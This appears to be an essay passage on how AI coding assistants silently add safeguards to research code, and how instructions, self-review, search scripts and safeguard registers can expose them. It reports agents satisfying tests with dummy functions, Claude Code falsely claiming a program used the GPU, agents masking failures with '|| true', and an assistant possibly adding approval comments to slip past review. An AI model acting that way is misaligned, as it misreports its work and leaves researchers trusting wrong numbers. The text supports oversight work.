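Testing safeguards one by one takes time, so it is worth asking the assistant to add fewer. Coding agents such as Claude Code read a file of standing instructions, usually called `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, at the start of each session. The rules in these files mostly concern code conventions, building the software and the agent's workflow, according to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of open-source projects. An experimenter can also use the file to specify how a program should fail.

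### Instructions for the assistant

The LessWrong post on guardrailing recommends telling the assistant to write code that fails early when an assumption is wrong. The code should pass errors to its caller instead of logging a warning, skip existence checks for data that should always be there, and never return an invalid default. Fred Hutch's *Writing scientific code using agents* (2025), a guide by a computational biologist, gives similar rules and explains why assistants need them. A web server should keep running when it receives bad input, so most programmers value code that keeps running despite errors, but a scientific program should stop as soon as its input differs from what the scientist expects. In the guide's example, a program that can't find a model raises an error with the model's name instead of loading the first model available.

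*Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) relies more on tests. It advises researchers to describe the expected behavior in tests before asking for code. It also warns that agents may satisfy such tests with placeholder data or dummy functions, and that researchers have to check claims of success themselves. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack, one of the paper's co-authors, describes such a false claim in The Transmitter's *AI-assisted coding*. Claude Code wrote a version of a brain-imaging tool that was supposed to run on a GPU and reported that it did, but a quick test showed that the program wasn't using the GPU.

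The ten rules are for software that people will use more than once, and one of them needs adapting for experiments. That rule suggests asking the assistant for tests of error handling, malformed inputs and numerical stability. If such a test only requires the program not to crash, the assistant can pass it by adding a safeguard, so the test should name the error the program must raise, as in this example for the testing library pytest.

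```python
def test_empty_question_file():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError, match="no questions"):
        accuracy(answers=[], questions=[])
```

The published instructions cover errors and fallbacks but don't mention epsilon terms, clamps or normalization. This sample covers both groups.

```text
This code runs a research experiment. A crash is better than a wrong number.
- Catch an exception only if the research plan says how to treat that failure.
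- If data, a setting or a method is missing, raise an error that names it.
  Do not substitute anything.
- Add an epsilon, clamp, rescaling step or NaN replacement only if the plan
  specifies it. If a calculation is unstable, stop and explain the problem.
- Finish by listing every line that catches an error or alters a value to keep
  the program running.
```

The exceptions for the research plan protect safeguards that the plan specifies, such as the epsilon in Adam. The last rule helps the reviewer even if the assistant breaks the others. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) offers some support for this rule. The study added a sentence asking agents to point out, in their final reply, any conflict between a project's documentation and its code, and both agents tested reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs. A list of the assistant's own safeguards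 may be less complete, because the assistant first has to recognise a line as a safeguard.

### How well assistants follow instructions

Nobody seems to have measured whether instructions like these reduce the number of silent safeguards. The closest evidence is the ParanoiaEval result described earlier, in which an instruction that limited checking cut the rate of unnecessary precautions by about two-thirds. However, not all of those precautions were added code.

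In general, coding agents follow instructions inconsistently. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, had a language model write a script to check each rule in instruction files from real projects, then ran the scripts on the changes agents made while the rules were in force. Of the 2,053 rules they could check, agents always followed 54.4% and never followed 37.3%. Average compliance was 59.8%, and it was lower for rules about testing (49.2%) than for rules about how to write the code (63.6%). The study has no separate category for error handling.

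Many of these figures rest on very little data, because the typical rule applied to only three changes. But when Voria and colleagues kept only rules that applied to at least five changes, agents still followed 86% of them either always or never. An experimenter who sees the assistant ignore a rule once should probably not expect it to follow that rule next time.

The checking scripts also had a silent default. When Voria and colleagues gave them a change that touched no relevant file, 62.3% reported compliance. The researchers filtered out irrelevant changes for this reason, but any that got through would have raised the compliance rate. Other errors made some scripts too strict, and only 67 of the 94 scripts checked manually implemented their rule correctly. The study had no comparison group without the rules, so the agents may have done some of what the rules required anyway.

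McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, avoided that last problem with an artificial rule. Claude Code had to begin every function with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the rule, it never wrote that comment in 1,669 functions. Over 1,650 sessions, neither the length of the file (25 to 500 lines) nor the position of the rule made a detectable difference to compliance. However, the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each additional function the agent wrote. If 95% of functions complied at first and the decline were steady, about 89% would comply fifteen functions later. McMillan found this pattern while exploring the data, and the decline was uneven, so it is only moderate evidence for starting a fresh session during long tasks.

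Practitioners describe similar experiences. Goedecke passes on a tip that assistants stop writing fallbacks if the prompt forbids them several times in capital letters. In *Coding with AI*, a chapter of the online textbook *Better Code, Better Science*, Poldrack reports that Claude Code had trouble following a rule to write failing tests before the code, though it mostly complied after a reminder. Another programmer complains that assistants add `|| true` to shell commands, which makes a script ignore a failure. When told to stop, they tend to make the script print an error message but still continue with bad data.

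Automatic checks seem to work better than written rules alone. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites ContextCov, a tool that turns the rules in an instruction file into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% with the same rules in the prompt alone. The paper also cites a study in which agents that got no reminder opened a project's separate policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. The rules should therefore go in the file that the agent loads automatically.

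### Agents as reviewers of their own code

A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests having the assistant review its finished changes and replace placeholder values with descriptive errors, because a model that fails to follow every instruction while writing may still recognise a violation afterwards. This is plausible, but studies of self-review suggest that the results depend heavily on how the request is worded.

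Asking an assistant to check its code again, without saying what to look for, achieves little. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an agent repeatedly checked its own repairs to 500 software bugs. Between 78% and 85% of the checks led to no change in the code, although most of the final repairs were wrong. The procedure fixed 36.8% of the bugs, compared with 37.8% for a single attempt.

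Mohsin and colleagues then trained the model to write better tests, instead of instructing it to. They created broken versions of each repair and rewarded tests that rejected them. The share of accepted repairs that were right rose from 26.8% to 41.7%, so even the trained model's tests accepted more wrong repairs than right ones. The study used a fairly small open model and did not look at safeguards. But any reviewer can use its scoring method, which gave no credit to a test that passed both with and without the repair. A test for a removed safeguard should likewise fail when someone puts the safeguard back.

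Agents do much better when someone tells them what is wrong. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected 212 cases in which a programmer's change introduced a defect that a later change repaired. In one case, the testing program pytest began to recognise Python environments by a marker file that one popular kind of environment lacked, so it started running tests that belonged to installed packages. Patel and colleagues gave eleven models the original tasks without mentioning the defects. On average, the models completed 60.7% of the tasks, but also avoided the defect in only 14.8% of cases. When told about the defects, they resolved 91.2% of them.

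These cases are harder than average, because the original programmers and their reviewers had missed the defects too. Still, most of the repairs were easy, and 129 of the 212 defects produced a wrong result without raising an error. Asking the models to think ahead helped some of them (Claude Opus 5 improved by 11 percentage points), but those models often completed fewer of the original tasks. Popular code-review instructions for agents didn't help. Asking an assistant to anticipate every problem may also lead it to add more safeguards, though Patel and colleagues did not count safeguards.

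Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, studied longer projects, in which agents worked through 20 requests in a row, each building on the previous results. Only 51% of these chains ended with every test passing. Agents usually submitted their work once their own tests passed. If that work was wrong, the next request was about twice as likely to fail as it was after correct work. When asked whether a finished piece of code was correct, models were right 53% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

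When agents received an external message that verification had failed and had one chance to repair the code, the completion rate rose from 51% to 59%. They repaired between a tenth and a third of their mistakes with only that message, and between a quarter and a half when it also named the failing test. The extra repairs sometimes broke tests that had passed before.

The second pass should therefore start from the output of a search and name each line.

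```text
For each line below, either quote the sentence of the research plan that
requires it, or replace it with an error that states what went wrong.
Do not change any other line. List the lines you could not decide.
```

Doing this after every request is better than waiting until the end of the project, because later code may depend on the safeguard. The reviewer should then repeat the search and rerun the tests.

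### Dividing the review

Review should start with a fixed search, although the search can't show whether anyone intended the lines it finds. The experimenter can mark intended lines with a numbered comment, such as `# guard 3`, that refers to an entry in a list of approved safeguards. This script prints every suspicious line that lacks such a comment and reports a failure, so a team can use it to block the change.

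```python
import re, sys

risky = re.compile(r"clamp|clip|nan_to_num|except|1e-\d")
missing = [f"{path}:{n}: {line.strip()}"
           for path in sys.argv[1:]
           for n, line in enumerate(open(path), 1)
           if risky.search(line) and "# guard " not in line]
sys.exit("\n".join(missing) or None)
```

The script will also flag a learning rate of 1e-3, and it needs more patterns to catch fallbacks that don't use a handler. An assistant could learn to add the comments itself, so they are useful only if a person approves the list.

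An AI reviewer is more useful for narrow questions about the lines the search finds, such as which values reach a clamp or where a default value goes next. Fred Hutch recommends having an agent translate code back into mathematical notation, which makes an extra constant in a formula much easier to see. The comparison of AIRA's scanner with a model reviewer suggested that a broad request to find problems is less reliable.

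AI reviewers can also ask for more safeguards. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Of the best AI reviewer's criticisms, 60.0% met all three quality standards, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. But in one of the printed examples, an AI reviewer ran a paper's code on a singular matrix, found that it raised an exception, and criticized the code for having no threshold for small values and no fallback path when a matrix is nearly singular.

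The criticism is reasonable for a method that other people will run unattended. But in an experiment the exception is useful, and an assistant that followed the advice could replace it with a silent fallback. As an alternative, the AI reviewer suggested reporting how close the matrices in the paper's runs came to being singular, which would provide the missing information without changing the calculation.

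A second AI reviewer may add less than a human one. In the same study, two AI reviewers raised similar points 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. The study used older models, but AI reviewers with similar training may still miss the same problems.

A person who understands the experiment should judge every safeguard between the raw data and the reported number that can change a value, drop a case or alter what the model learns. A program can show that a floor at zero changed 900 scores, but a person has to decide whether a negative score means anything. Bridgeford and colleagues hold the scientist fully responsible for such decisions, whoever wrote the code. The AI reviewer can check error handlers around plots and progress bars on its own.

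### What audits of papers and code can find

Several groups have built systems that check published papers against their code. None of the three below has a category for silent safeguards, although each might find some by accident.

In *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can predict the problems people have when they try to reproduce a paper. They collected 7,553 problems users had reported on GitHub for the code of 1,149 machine-learning papers. The agents read each paper and its code without running anything and listed the likely problems, and another model compared the first ten with the users' reports. On papers from ICLR 2026, the best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, found something related to at least one reported problem for 89.7% of papers, at an average cost of $1.26.

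That figure overstates how thorough the agents are. A finding could count as related if it concerned the same evaluation code but a different fault, which would be little help to someone looking for one bad line. The agent matched only 25.4% of the individual problems exactly. The study's false positive rate of 3.5% covers only reports of problems that the authors had already fixed, not other false alarms.

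Li and colleagues classify more than half of the reported problems as "silent wrong setup", and another of their categories is "silent wrong number". A safeguard could cause either. But every problem in the collection is one that a user noticed, so the results can't show how well agents find safeguards that no one has noticed.

*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes an audit that ran papers' code and involved their authors. For each table and figure, authors stated which command produced it, what output to expect and how much the numbers might vary. An agent then checked 133 results from 36 papers accepted at a conference, and human reviewers approved each complaint before the authors saw it. The audit raised 20 issues in ten papers, including missing code and differences between the code and the paper.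 All 20 were closed after authors' responses and further checks, although some results remained unverified.

A successful run didn't always mean that the code was fine, since 3 of the 48 successful checks still led to a request to the authors. Of the 85 unsuccessful checks, 68 needed no action, often because of limits such as restricted data or long computing times.

*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents ReAgent, a tool for checking papers written by AI agents. ReAgent first compares each claim with the code, then runs the relevant experiments. Its list of faults comes closest to covering fallbacks, because it includes hard-coded results, modules that the program skips and synthetic data in place of the stated dataset. It has no entry for clamps, epsilon terms or swallowed exceptions. Of 188 agent-written projects, 92 could not be checked, mostly because a dataset or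 trained model was unavailable.

Rerunning the code would miss many safeguards even if all the material were available. In the worked case with a floor at zero, the original run and a rerun of the same code both give a gap of 0.040, so an audit would record a perfect match.

### A safeguard register

Authors could make these lines visible by publishing a short table of safeguards with their code. Nobody has tested whether this would reduce errors. Both rows below are constructed examples, and the first comes from the worked case.

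| No. | Location | Form | Constant | Who requested it | Firing count, A and B | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `score.py`, line 88 | Clamp on scores | Lower limit of 0 | Nobody; the assistant added it | 20 and 900 of 10,000 | Reduced the gap from 0.110 to 0.040; now removed |
| 2 | `client.py`, line 31 | Retry after a timeout | 3 attempts | The research plan | 14 and 17 of 10,000 | Leaving out the retried answers changes the gap by less than 0.001 |

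The first row stays in the register after the experimenter removes the clamp, because someone may compare the new result with an earlier draft or reuse the old code. The second row lets a reader confirm that timeouts were rare and about equally common in both conditions. The row numbers match the comments in the code, so a reader can easily find one from the other.

The program should write the firing counts to a file with the results, since counts copied by hand soon go out of date. A person has to supply the entry for who requested the safeguard. The entry for its effect should come from the tests described in the previous section, and can be "not tested". The register should also list the versions of the main libraries.

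A conference could attach the register to a checklist like the one Dong and colleagues used, which already has a row for each table and figure. An auditor who reran the code could then compare the firing counts as well as the final numbers.

However, such declarations can mislead auditors. Dong and colleagues found that authors' answers influenced which code the agent inspected and what it asked for. They also cite an experiment in which rewriting the explanations on a checklist made an AI evaluation more favorable, although the papers hadn't changed. Auditors should therefore run their own search before they read the register. Comparing the two also exposes careless omissions, for example when the register has two rows but the search found 40 unexplained hits.

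Reviewing a small project takes a moderate amount of time. If the search returns 40 lines and a reviewer needs two minutes to sort each one, sorting takes 80 minutes. If eight of the lines touch the measured quantity, and counting and testing each takes 15 minutes on saved scores, the total is about three hours and twenty minutes. Testing a safeguard that acts during training can take far longer. With six pairs of seeds, it could require up to twelve training runs, so it makes sense to count first and retrain only for safeguards that fired.

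Counting also slows training slightly if the program copies the count from the GPU at every step. Keeping a running total on the GPU and reading it at the end avoids most of the delay. Nobody would read a long register, so authors can keep it short by listing only safeguards that can affect the measured quantity and grouping identical ones.

### Matching the effort to the stakes

Few experiments justify all this work. The table suggests a minimum for three common uses of a result.

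| Use of the result | Review | Register |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Run the search, print the firing counts and read about 20 raw outputs | None; keep the counts with the results |
| Main claim of a paper | A person judges every safeguard that touches the measured quantity and repeats the analysis without those that fired | Published with the code |
| Safety decision | Someone who did not run the experiment does the same, plants faults to test the counters and runs positive controls | Given in full to the people who decide, including tests that were inconclusive |

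Pilots should get at least the short check, because people rarely repeat a disappointing one. They usually repeat a promising pilot before they publish, which gives them another chance to discover a false success. But if a pilot disappointed because a fallback ran in place of the new method, the idea may never be tested again. The best time to look at the firing counts is therefore just before abandoning an idea.

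For a safety decision, the rows that remain uncertain can matter more than the rest. In the earlier example of two equally harmful models, one looked safer only because of unreadable verdicts. With the register, the people deciding could see that the ranking depended on 90 answers nobody had read, and have them read before releasing either model.
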